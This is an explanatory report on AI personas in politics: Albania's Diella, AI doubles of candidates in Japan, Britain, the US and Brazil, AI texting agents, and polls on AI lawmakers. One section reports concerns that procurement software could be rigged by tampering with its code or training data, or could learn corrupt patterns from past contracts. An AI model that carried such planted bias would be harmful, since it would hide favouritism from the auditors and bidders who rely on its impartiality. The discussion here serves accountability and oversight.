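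Rama already planned to use AI in public procurement, the process by which a government invites companies to bid for its contracts. Procurement is a sensitive area in Albania. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites data showing that prosecutors have pursued 30 former high officials in corruption cases and that courts have convicted ten. Amendments to the procurement law in 2024 allowed AI to help draft requests for proposals, support digital auctions, handle complaints and monitor contracts. According to Tirfax News, Rama promised in spring 2025 that AI would power 95 per cent of the process and that the system would be fully operational by the end of 2026.

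On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would join his cabinet and take charge of tenders. MercoPress (2025) quoted him as saying that bids had been "definitively removed from the hands of ministers" and were now "100% incorruptible". In *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the law firm Akin Gump described the job as assessing each submission independently and objectively.

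Diella did not legally become a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the 16-member cabinet the president approved on 15 September did not include Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. DW explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister had no constitutional basis, and that existing laws did not define who was legally accountable for what an AI system does.

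The decree names a politician, so Albanians can find the person behind Diella more easily than Wisconsin's voters could find who was behind the texts about Chris Taylor. But the duty to set up and run a system does not clearly include answering for each contract it might influence.

The opposition Democratic Party challenged Diella in court, arguing among other things that a mechanism that cannot take responsibility should not perform public tasks. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reported that judges were expected to rule on 2 June 2026. The decree complicates the challenge because there may be no appointment to annul if Diella is only software under Rama's supervision. If Diella is legally a minister, the appointment conflicts with Article 100. Albanian media were still calling Diella a minister in November 2026.

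Diella first appeared in parliament on 18 September 2025, during the debate on the new government's programme. Rama gave up the floor to a video in which the avatar, in traditional costume, said "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025).

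Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or plans. The session supports part of that argument. An Albanian government has to justify itself to parliament, and parliament hardly questioned it that day. But the avatar was not the only cause. Opposition members disputed the May election and chose to disrupt the debate, and the speaker chose to cut it short.

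### What Diella has decided

Diella does not appear to have decided any tender. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". In May 2026 Brojka wrote that AKSHI was expected to acquire a different AI system for procurement. She described Rama's announcements about Diella as political communication that bordered on public relations. On 7 October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* included a promise that AI would start being used in procurement that autumn.

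Rama now describes a more modest role for Diella. In a speech marking 30 years of public procurement in Albania, published by the Council of Ministers, he said that Diella would collect and process the data for each tender while "the competent commission" would continue to make the final decision. He was replying to sceptics, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had warned that people can manipulate algorithms. Rama promised that every step would be open to audit and that anyone could review the process by hand.

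In the same speech, Rama said that over the previous year the government had moved procurement from ministries and main agencies to a body named the Central Purchasing Operator. This administrative reform took control of bids away from ministers, and it could have happened without any AI. 24 Orë reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* that Diella presented the new centralised model in a video message in November 2026.

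Diella's other appearances have also been as a presenter. Dervishi (2026) recounts in *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?* that in August Rama publicly asked Diella for its opinion of the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro. The reply praised her as a colleague with valuable experience in public service. At the end of October, Abc News' *Risitë e Diellës në e-Albania* still presented Diella as part of the services website where it had started.

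If procurement does move to AI, the commission's ability to check decisions will depend largely on what information it can see. Albania holds thousands of procurements a year, and Rama has said that a very high percentage of the work will be done without human intervention. If the commission gets all its information from the software, it may have little basis for questioning the software's output. Its members would then be legally accountable for decisions that the software had mostly made.

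European law gives Albania's government a further reason to keep a human at the end of the process. The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but on Brojka's reading, a procurement system might escape that class if it only does preparatory work that a human later reviews. Albania is not yet bound by the Act but hopes to join the EU by 2030. If a commission merely signed what the software produced, the government could claim the lighter duties with little of the review that justifies them.

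### How software could hide corruption

Rigging a tender normally requires people to collude, and any of them might talk. Kayser-Bril argues that using software outsiders cannot audit would make exposure much less likely. Someone could alter the code or tamper with its training data so that favoured companies win, without bribing an official. He presents this as a danger, not as something Rama has done.

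Brojka describes how the same result could occur without tampering. If a model is trained on past contracts, many of which officials awarded corruptly, it may learn to prefer the companies that benefited. Its choices would then repeat the old corruption while looking impartial. She proposes removing suspect tenders from the training data, which requires someone to identify them first.

Full audits would address most of Kayser-Bril's argument, since tampering leaves traces that a competent auditor could look for. Brojka's problem would be harder to detect, because a process could be properly documented at every step and still produce an unfair result. Outsiders need access to check for either problem. DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and AKSHI did not reply when Brojka asked about the planned procurement system.

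### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, who were placed under house arrest, as Tirana Times reported in *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The agency, which had built the government's best-known symbol of clean tenders, was suspected of rigging its own tenders.

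IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors allege that senior officials steered contracts from the agency, AKSHI, to a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

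No court has established any of this. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted any of them, and the investigation continued. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Albania's AI minister a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. Gazment Bardhi, the Democratic Party's parliamentary leader, has dismissed the minister as a propaganda invention that covers the administration's failings.

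There is little evidence that the government deliberately used Diella to cover up corruption. No one has shown that Diella had a role in the tenders under investigation, or that it concealed them in the way Kayser-Bril fears. Fortune noted in 2025 that the opposition had not explained how the government would use Diella to hide corruption, and prosecutors still acted three months after its appointment. The charge is more persuasive if it means that Diella drew attention away from corruption. Rama promised that Diella would make tenders incorruptible before it was handling any, and foreign media covered the promise widely.

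According to Startmag, Rama has defended AKSHI by crediting digital services with ending queues at government offices and cutting costs for families and businesses. Those benefits may be real, but they don't disprove the allegations, since an agency can run a useful website and still award contracts corruptly.

Rama defended Diella more fully at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, a week after ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) marked the minister's first anniversary with a report on the investigation. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said Albania had created Diella to make services easier to reach, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable, not to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He told the assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the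 public must still be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can call to account.

This is close to what Rama's critics had asked for, and it is hard to reconcile with the promise a year earlier that humans would no longer decide tenders. Albania had not finished the job by Rama's own standard. Brojka found that the 2024 amendments do not say how officials will monitor an AI procurement system or which institution will be liable when it goes wrong.

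### Who answers, and how voters respond

When Rama announced Diella, some Albanians predicted that it would take the blame for other people's wrongdoing. The Express Tribune quoted a Facebook user who wrote, "Stealing will continue and Diella will be blamed." The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also raised the worry that political avatars could become convenient scapegoats.

So far, legal action has targeted people and institutions. Prosecutors charged officials and businesspeople. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued, saying this use went beyond the original agreement, which covered only the e-Albania service. DW lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and a private company involved in producing the avatar. Bisha is seeking €1 million in damages, and the government denies misusing her likeness.

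Both disputes concern human actions, such as awarding a contract or using a recording, so neither shows what would happen if a company lost a tender because of an AI system's assessment. The company would have to establish how the system had scored its bid and whether the fault lay with the commission, the Central Purchasing Operator, AKSHI or a supplier. Nobody can tell how an Albanian court would divide that responsibility until AI takes part in real tenders.

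The election results are even weaker evidence of how voters react to AI. Endacott and Miller were minor candidates who would probably have lost without it, and no one ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison. Endacott's earlier defeat in Rochdale is not a fair comparison because he was standing for a different office, in a different town and for a major party. Matsuda's decline in Tama might mean that voters had tired of the idea, but it might equally reflect his opponents or the loss of novelty. Polls and experiments on replacing politicians with AI test people's reactions more directly.

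Diella has not faced voters at all. Albanians elected their parliament in May 2025, four months before Rama brought the avatar into his government.

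## AI doubles of politicians and AI campaign agents

Most AI personas that voters meet during a campaign speak for a human candidate, as either AI doubles or AI campaign agents. Public information about them comes from news reports, vendors and the campaigns. These sources usually show who built a persona and sometimes how many people used it, but they seldom include what it told any particular voter.

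### Takahiro Anno and his party

Takahiro Anno's team built AI Anno, an avatar that used his manifesto to answer questions, for his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, by a developer who was following the race, describes a service that took questions day and night on YouTube Live and by phone. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that it answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream.

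Anno ran without party backing and came fifth of 56 candidates. Nishio, who worked on the campaign, reports in *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* that Anno won 154,638 votes, or 2.3 per cent, a record for a candidate in their thirties. Nobody knows how many of those votes the avatar won. Few campaigns have told outsiders as much about how an AI double works as Anno's did. The digest lists articles in which the team explained how AI Anno generated its answers, how people helped to improve them and what had gone wrong.

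The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, had a double in the same race. SoraNews24's *Governor of Tokyo releases official AI version of herself* (2024) shows the first edition of "AI Yuriko News", a short video whose caption explained that AI Yuriko was standing in while the governor was busy with her official duties. Viewers couldn't ask it questions, so this double was closer to an advertisement with an AI presenter.

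In 2024 Anno also posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code, and invited anyone to suggest changes. His team accepted 87 of them. One user proposed public funding for a vaccine for pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and it was in the platform a day later. Since few voters know how to use GitHub, the team then built a chatbot that turns a conversation into a formal proposal.

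The chatbot greatly increased the number of proposals, but few of those made through it were accepted. According to Schneier and Sanders, Anno's new party, Team Mirai, received about 9,700 suggestions for the first full version of its manifesto, 98 per cent of them through the chatbot. It accepted 348. Of these, 190 came through the chatbot, which was about 2 per cent of the suggestions made that way. The party accepted most of the 200 or so that arrived by other routes. This difference may be because people who can edit a manifesto directly write better proposals, or because some of them work closely with the party.

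Anno decides which proposals to accept, so he is easier to hold to account than Steve Endacott, who promised to vote as a panel told him. Anno puts his name to the manifesto and can't blame its contents on the people who made suggestions. He told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use such tools may not be typical and that the AI may misrepresent what they say, so he uses the tools to find ideas and doesn't count suggestions as votes.

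Team Mirai also runs an AI interviewer that asks people about topics such as a bill to shrink parliament, and it publishes each session without the person's name. The interviewer had conducted more than 8,200 interviews by 7 December 2025. Outsiders can read the questions and check the party's summary against the published sessions. This weakens the argument that AI conversations with voters are bound to escape scrutiny, although people may be more willing to have an interview published than a private exchange about how they will vote.

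Anno won a seat in the upper house in July 2025. In February 2026 Team Mirai took 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, more than twice its target of five, with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 per cent, by Asia Times' count. The party again used a chatbot to explain its proposals, and it had received nearly 39,000 questions by the time The Star published *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026). But analysts in that article attribute much of the party's success to its support for keeping the consumption tax on food, which its rivals wanted to suspend. The results show that voters will elect a party that campaigns with AI personas, but they don't show that the personas win votes.

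### AI Mark and the Dean Machine

In August 2025 Mark Sewards, the Labour member for Leeds South West and Morley, became the first British MP to offer constituents an AI version of himself. Jackson (2025), in *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP*, describes a cartoon made from his photograph that speaks in his real voice. Neural Voice, Endacott's company, built it. Sewards, in *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology*, recalls that the firm's head, Jeremy Smith, came up with the idea and suggested that constituents would benefit from a version of their MP that never sleeps.

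Neural Voice gave Sewards AI Mark as a donation in kind. His entry in the register of MPs' interests, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Mark Sewards*, lists the "creation and hosting of an AI voice assistant" at £3,000. UK Parliament (2025) published the entry on 1 September, less than a month after he accepted the gift. A constituent who checked the register could learn that the company supplying the MP's voice was also his donor and stood to gain from the publicity, but someone who only talked with AI Mark could easily miss this.

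The reception was mostly hostile. Critics accused Sewards of laziness, and Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy* objected to the whole idea. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* calls the avatar "vacuous" and treats it as an example of politicians using AI to broadcast their likeness when they could use it to learn from constituents. That criticism is only partly fair, because the system can forward concerns to Sewards's staff and logs conversations for them, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *UK MP Launches AI Version of Himself to Connect With Voters*. Smith defended the project in The Nightly's *A British politician made an AI clone of himself*, saying that politicians have been out of reach for too long and have only so many hours in a day. Sewards called the results "both predictable and, I'd argue, useful".

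A constituent who gets bad advice from AI Mark knows to complain to Sewards and can vote against him at the next election, but getting him to accept responsibility could be harder. A reader commenting on the Schneier essay quoted a notice from the chatbot's page, which describes AI Mark as a prototype and warns that "not everything it says should be taken as fact". The warning is honest, but it also lets Sewards argue, as Google tried to in Munich, that users should have checked. Constituents might reasonably expect more from something that answers in their MP's voice.

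Clark Dean, an Atlanta businessman seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Georgia, launched an AI persona called the "Dean Machine" on his website on 16 April 2026. It answers questions about his policies at any hour and in several languages, according to BriefGlance's *Georgia's 'Dean Machine'* (2026), which relies heavily on the campaign's press release. Dean said, "We're not trying to trick anyone," and the site states that the persona is an AI tool and not the candidate.

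A language model can't give a politician the absolutely precise control over his message that BriefGlance attributes to the Dean Machine. Dean promised voters "straight answers", but if his AI double had misstated his tax policy, he would have had to honour the mistake or disown the double. Neither the campaign nor BriefGlance published transcripts or error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether it made such mistakes.

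The campaign's staff also analysed the questions people asked to learn what worried Georgians. They couldn't easily connect a question with a particular voter because the site required no login or personal details. By contrast, a campaign that texts people already has their phone numbers and can add each answer to its records on them.

### Doubles that somebody else controls

A bot version of Dean Phillips went online before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary. It belonged to We Deserve Better, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend without limit to help a candidate if it does not coordinate that spending with the campaign. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers founded the committee, and the investor Bill Ackman gave it $1 million. NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that the committee hired a start-up named Delphi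 to build the bot, which talked with visitors in real time and carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool.

Although the bot carried a disclaimer, OpenAI, whose model powered it, closed Delphi's account days before the vote. In a statement quoted in Rappler's *OpenAI suspends bot developer*, OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Delphi said it had believed the bot was allowed.

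The rule against coordination exists to keep outside money at a distance from candidates, but the more closely a committee follows it, the less control the candidate has over a double speaking in his name. Yet voters who disliked the bot's answers could punish only Phillips. A software company did impose a penalty by enforcing its terms of service, as OpenAI did when it cut off Victor Miller in Cheyenne later that year.

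Don Beyer's challengers had an avatar stand in for the congressman at a debate he had declined to join. They had an obvious interest in making him look bad, and he had no control over the answers. The stunt arguably still served accountability by drawing attention to an incumbent's refusal to debate, but that argument depends on the avatar giving Beyer's positions accurately, which requires a lot of trust in his opponents.

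Members of the public can also take control of a politician's double. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson withdrew an AI tool from his campaign website after people used it to make images in which he appeared to seek Hitler's endorsement, according to Schneier on Security.

### Jair Bolsonaro's avatar

The most contested AI double of 2026 appeared in Brazil. Former president Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a sentence of 27 years and three months for plotting a coup. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice overseeing the sentence, had barred him from using social media, directly or through other people. On 25 July the Liberal Party held a convention in São Paulo to nominate his son Flávio for president and showed delegates a video of an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro.

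Stan (2026), in *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*, reports that the video lasted 46 seconds and opened with the admission "What you see here is not me." The script then continued in the first person. The Brazilian Report quotes the avatar as calling itself "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asking the party to receive Flávio "with open arms".

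The party had considered something like this well before the convention. Jornal do Tocantins' *Plano do PL para contornar campanha sem Bolsonaro* describes a plan to make up for Bolsonaro's absence with cardboard cut-outs and AI. Some party members opposed it because they feared that candidates he did not support would copy the idea. Their concern was justified, because an endorsement is useful to voters when the endorser chooses who receives it, and anyone with the software can create a double that endorses a candidate he did not choose.

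Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to explain whether their client had authorised the video. If Bolsonaro had authorised it, he had broken the court's order and could go back to prison. If he had not, Moraes wrote, Flávio and the party had defied the order and might also have made an illegal deepfake by linking Bolsonaro to a candidate without his express permission.

The lawyers replied that Bolsonaro had not authorised the endorsement and could not have, because he had been unable to receive visitors since 17 July and a separate order kept Flávio away from him for 90 days. But they added that his sons had long used his image in politics without objection from him, because of the natural trust between a father and his children. Supporters could therefore take the endorsement as genuine while Bolsonaro bore no responsibility for making it. Correio Braziliense printed the reply alongside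 *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026), which describes the wider dispute between Brazil's two top courts.

José Jance Marques, a lawyer who studies AI, doubted the denial. He told Souza that Bolsonaro must have taken part, because the main cloning platforms make a person read phrases and codes live before copying their face or voice. His reasoning holds only if the party used one of those platforms. Other software can imitate a public figure from existing recordings, and many hours of Bolsonaro's speeches are online.

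An alliance led by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party had meanwhile complained to the Superior Electoral Court. Brazil's election rules ban deepfakes in campaigning but allow labelled AI images. Flávio's lawyers called the avatar a "technological doll", no different from the paper puppets and masks that campaigns have always used, and pointed to the watermarks on the video. By August, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Flávio Bolsonaro defende ao TSE uso de IA sem aval* (2026), Flávio was defending the use of AI to depict people without their approval.

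On 1 September the court voted 4–3 not to fine him. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, found that the video addressed party members at a party event and did not explicitly ask for votes. Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, also found that streaming the convention online did not by itself turn it into advertising to the electorate. The dissenting judges thought the AI manipulation should count even if no one had asked for a vote.

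The judges also voted 5–2 to define a deepfake. The definition covers realistic synthetic content that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of any living, dead or fictional person (Jamaica Gleaner, *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*, 2026). The prohibition applies only when someone uses such content as electoral advertising. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, notes that the court then found that the election's most talked-about deepfake did not qualify.

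The video was very clearly labeled, and voters could easily identify who was responsible for it. Flávio and his party had shown it at their own convention, and his name would be on the ballot in October. But voters could not tell from the label whether Jair Bolsonaro had agreed to any of it. A journalist would normally ask him, but the court's restrictions made this very difficult. The electoral court's decision did not settle the question either, because the case depended on whether the video was an advertisement.

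### From Ashley to the texting agents

The first AI campaign agents made phone calls. Ashley, an AI caller used by Shamaine Daniels's campaign in 2023, identified itself as AI. By the 2026 midterm elections, most reported activity had moved to text messages.

Campaigns were texting voters before AI could write the messages. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that the market expanded in 2020, when candidates were struggling to reach voters in person. Landlines had been disappearing, and people had grown wary of opening the door to strangers. Texts, unlike social media posts, don't depend on an algorithm to reach people. Justice expects every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026, though many will not use AI to write them.

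A typical exchange starts with a message written by a person. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin texts, advises campaigns to keep this message to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Once the voter replies, the AI takes over and the system records the voter's concerns, which the campaign can use to decide what to send next. Someone who complains about property tax in May might get a message about it in October.

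The handover makes it harder for voters to know who is texting them. A person may have sent the first text, but by the third, another person or an AI may be answering with no obvious sign of the change. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, but in many other states voters depend on the campaign choosing to tell them.

Vendors emphasise that the agents listen to voters. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion supplies such agents, said he wanted "to put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". He also described the product, which works for the campaign, as a "trained AI employee" that can discuss police reform or taxes. Human canvassers have always taken notes on the people they meet, usually a few marks on a sheet, but an agent can keep everything a voter writes. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, said some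 people had talked to his company's agent for hours.

### What the vendors' figures amount to

Santalucia said Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held "over 20,000 to 30,000 conversations". He also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who do exchange ten or more texts. These figures can look inconsistent, because 30,000 conversations is only a little over 1 per cent of 2.5 million texts.

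| Figure | Contacts | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political's stated response rate | Not given | Not given | 5–10% |
| Vector Political's conversations per text sent | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |
| The Wisconsin texts for Defend Our Courts | 1.1 million voters | Just over 10,000 people who wrote back | About 0.9% |

The figures are consistent if Santalucia counts only long exchanges as conversations. If each of the 2.5 million texts went to a different person, a response rate of 5 to 10 per cent would produce 125,000 to 250,000 replies. If 10 to 20 per cent of those led to ten texts or more, there would be 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges, a range that includes his 20,000 to 30,000. Most of the remaining replies would be brief, and many could be requests to stop. Alternatively, the company may text the same people several times,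 and so reach far fewer than 2.5 million people.

The Wisconsin rate is much lower than the one Santalucia quotes, even though it appears to count everyone who answered. The comparison is rough because the two companies had different clients and may define a response differently. Still, the gap suggests that a buyer should ask how a vendor defines a response.

By either company's figures, nearly everyone on a campaign's list sees only the opening text. The AI deals only with the small minority who reply. Because these people chose to reply, they probably differ from other voters, and a campaign that treats their complaints as representative could easily misread the electorate.

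The business is growing quickly from a small base. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half that number when its chief executive, Tom Carroll, spoke to NPR. These figures come from the company, which has not published a client list to check them against.

### Why the clients stay quiet

Nobody knows how many campaigns use such agents. Vendors told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public. Santalucia said this is because candidates don't want to give away their "secret sauce" and can't predict how the public will react to the tool.

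The first reason is ordinary commercial caution. The second is more of a problem for accountability, because some campaigns keep quiet about using AI so that voters who might turn against them for it never find out. Clark Dean's campaign, by contrast, expected to benefit and put out a press release. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent candidates who expected praise, and they are a poor guide to how other candidates use the technology.

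The political risk may also differ by party. Experts told NPR that Republicans have been adapting to AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, thinks Democrats hesitate because objections to AI's environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions matter more to their side. If he is right, Democratic campaigns have more reason to hide their use of AI agents, and counts based on public announcements would overstate the gap between the parties.

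Some of the sharpest criticism comes from rival firms. Justice accepts AI for analysing data and guiding volunteers but said, "I don't think it's ethical to use generative A.I. to communicate with voters". He thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately when they are talking to a persuasive bot. In his view, a disclaimer would make the practice much better, but it "defeats the purpose" of political texting, which began as a way for people to reach other people.

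Justice and Nathan Rifkin, who worries about what users can lead a chatbot to write, both sell texting services that an AI agent could replace. This commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but firms in the same trade are also well placed to notice its problems. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, has a more practical objection. She argues that campaigns have used texting so much that people hate it, and that AI won't fix this.

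A voter who gets one of these texts can usually reply, but the reply goes to the agent. If she asks who is paying, the answer depends on what the campaign has told the agent to disclose. If the agent names its candidate, she at least has an office to call, but an outside group's agent may give her only the name of a committee, as in Wisconsin. She usually cannot see the agent's instructions or what the campaign or group has recorded about her.

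### Invented supporters

When supporters are invented, the public depends on someone else to discover who is behind them. In the best-documented recent case, the Friends for Peace texts, reporters soon identified the sponsor but did not establish until July that AI had written the messages. An election campaign could be over long before such an inquiry finished.

The reporters succeeded partly because the sponsor was a foreign government, and American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and file their contracts. A domestic committee has to report what it pays a vendor, but a payment listed as "digital services" would not reveal that the vendor had created a fake persona posing as a friendly neighbour. Foreign governments may therefore account for a larger share of the known cases than of all cases.

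Without such filings, researchers can still compare how accounts behave and establish that hundreds of them belong to one network, as Linvill and Warren did on X. But patterns in the posts may not be enough to identify who pays for the network. A reader who came across one of the accounts had even less evidence, since a single reply from a stranger gives little reason to suspect a network.

Recipients of the Friends for Peace texts could reply, but replying gave them no way to reach anyone with authority over the campaign. They had to follow the links and read the small print to find out who the sponsor was.

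Nobody can estimate how common invented supporters are from the known cases. A well-run network would leave researchers fewer patterns to find, and the people who pay for one have a stronger reason to keep quiet than any client of Convos or Vector Political. A candidate who pays for invented supporters would lose most of the benefit as soon as anyone noticed, while one who uses a labelled agent risks some embarrassment.

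## Surveys and experiments on what voters accept

Most survey respondents are wary of AI in politics, and they are warier of AI that replaces politicians than of AI that advises them. Yet some widely reported polls have found that 40 or 50 per cent would give an algorithm real power. Much of this contradiction probably comes from differences in the questions asked. Experiments on campaign chatbots are more relevant to accountability because they measure what people think of the organisation behind the AI.

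### Polls on AI in political office

According to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an algorithm. Support ranged from 31 per cent in the UK to 66 per cent in Spain. In China, 75 per cent of respondents supported the idea, while 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

The Spanish university surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries, NBC Washington reported. If it divided them evenly, it surveyed about 250 people per country, which gives each national result a margin of error of about six points either way. The 51 per cent matches a simple average of the nine European results, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting by population lowers it to roughly 50 per cent, so it is safer to say that Europeans were evenly split than that a majority was in favour.

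The university described this in its key findings as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", although the question was about only some of the seats. As recently as June 2026, Ted Lechterman, who works at the same university, wrote in Interaksyon that the poll had found "broad public support" for bringing AI into politics. The poll is now mainly of historical interest, because its respondents answered before ChatGPT existed and few of them can have had a real conversation with an AI system.

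In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (*Democracy by algorithm?*, 2025) asked people in the UK and Japan about two ideas that the earlier poll had not clearly distinguished. Respondents separately rated their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

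The 990 British respondents gave an average score of 2.12 to AI that assists and 1.40 to AI that decides. Nearly four in five gave AI that decides the lowest possible score. The 2,117 Japanese respondents were less hostile, with averages of 2.48 and 2.21. All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, so even AI that assists was unpopular. The results exclude anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, about a quarter of the British sample and almost a fifth of the Japanese one.

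British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps MPs. After controlling for general attitudes to AI, however, they were less favourable to AI that makes decisions in place of MPs. This suggests that at least some people care about who makes the final decision, because a single feeling for or against technology would not produce both results.

In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues (2024) ran three studies in the UK and found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, experts or citizens. They preferred it to give advice, and they thought it better suited to decisions with little ideological content. But few wanted to exclude it completely. Gudiño-Rosero notes that more than 60 per cent would approve of giving AI 25 per cent of the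 weight and politicians 75 per cent.

A quarter of the weight could give the AI more influence than that share suggests. Suppose the AI cast 25 of every 100 votes and a proposal needed more than 50 to pass. The proposal would need only a third of the politicians plus one vote if the AI supported it, but more than two-thirds of them if the AI opposed it. Voters could still remove the politicians, but after a close decision each politician could point out that the AI's votes had decided the outcome. The respondents may have meant something looser, such as advice that politicians take seriously.

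A poll of young Americans found much more favourable views. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. It found that 41 per cent supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy, while 49 per cent opposed the idea and 10 per cent were unsure. Support was higher among men (46 per cent) than women (37 per cent).

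The poll was sponsored by the Heartland Institute, which The Washington Times (2025) describes as a free-market organisation. The questionnaire, published as Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), also names the website StoppingSocialism.com as a sponsor. Donald Kendal, who directed the project, called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory" for a society that values liberty. Although Heartland did not want young people to support AI government, a high figure helped Kendal argue that young voters are turning to extreme alternatives, so the pollsters' methods deserve a close look.

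### Why the answers differ so much

| Poll | What AI would do | What else people read in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | Take some seats in parliament | The algorithm would use their data "to maximise your interests" | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | Take decisions for politicians | AI will advance over the next few years | Average support of 1.40 out of 5 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan |
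| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Control most public policy | Many Americans are unhappy with officials and politicians, and AI might keep improving | 41% of likely voters under 40 in favour |

The 2021 question described a benefit but no drawbacks. An algorithm that reliably maximised a citizen's interests would be better than most human representatives, so respondents could support it without believing that anyone could build it. They also had only four answers to choose from, two in favour and two against, with no "don't know" option.

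IE University had asked a different question two years earlier, in *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), and only a quarter of respondents wanted AI to make important decisions about running their country. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, and the countries were not all the same, but support is unlikely to have doubled in two years. Respondents to the 2021 survey also seemed unready to be governed by software, since only 30 per cent of Europeans would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments. At least a fifth of them must therefore have supported an algorithm in parliament while preferring a human to handle their own claim.

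Rasmussen's question began with two sentences of background, one of which said that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. The Washington Times left those sentences out when it printed the question, so its readers could not see what respondents had been told first. The pollsters also gave background before asking about AI control of the world's largest militaries. They mentioned the war in Ukraine and presented the proposal as a way to reduce deaths, and 35 per cent supported it.

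The pollsters themselves explain support for AI lawmakers mainly as distrust of human politicians. Diego Rubio, who directed IE University's research centre in 2019, told TechCentral that the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), his colleague Oscar Jonsson spoke of a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. Kendal thought many young people were asking how AI could make broken institutions any worse.

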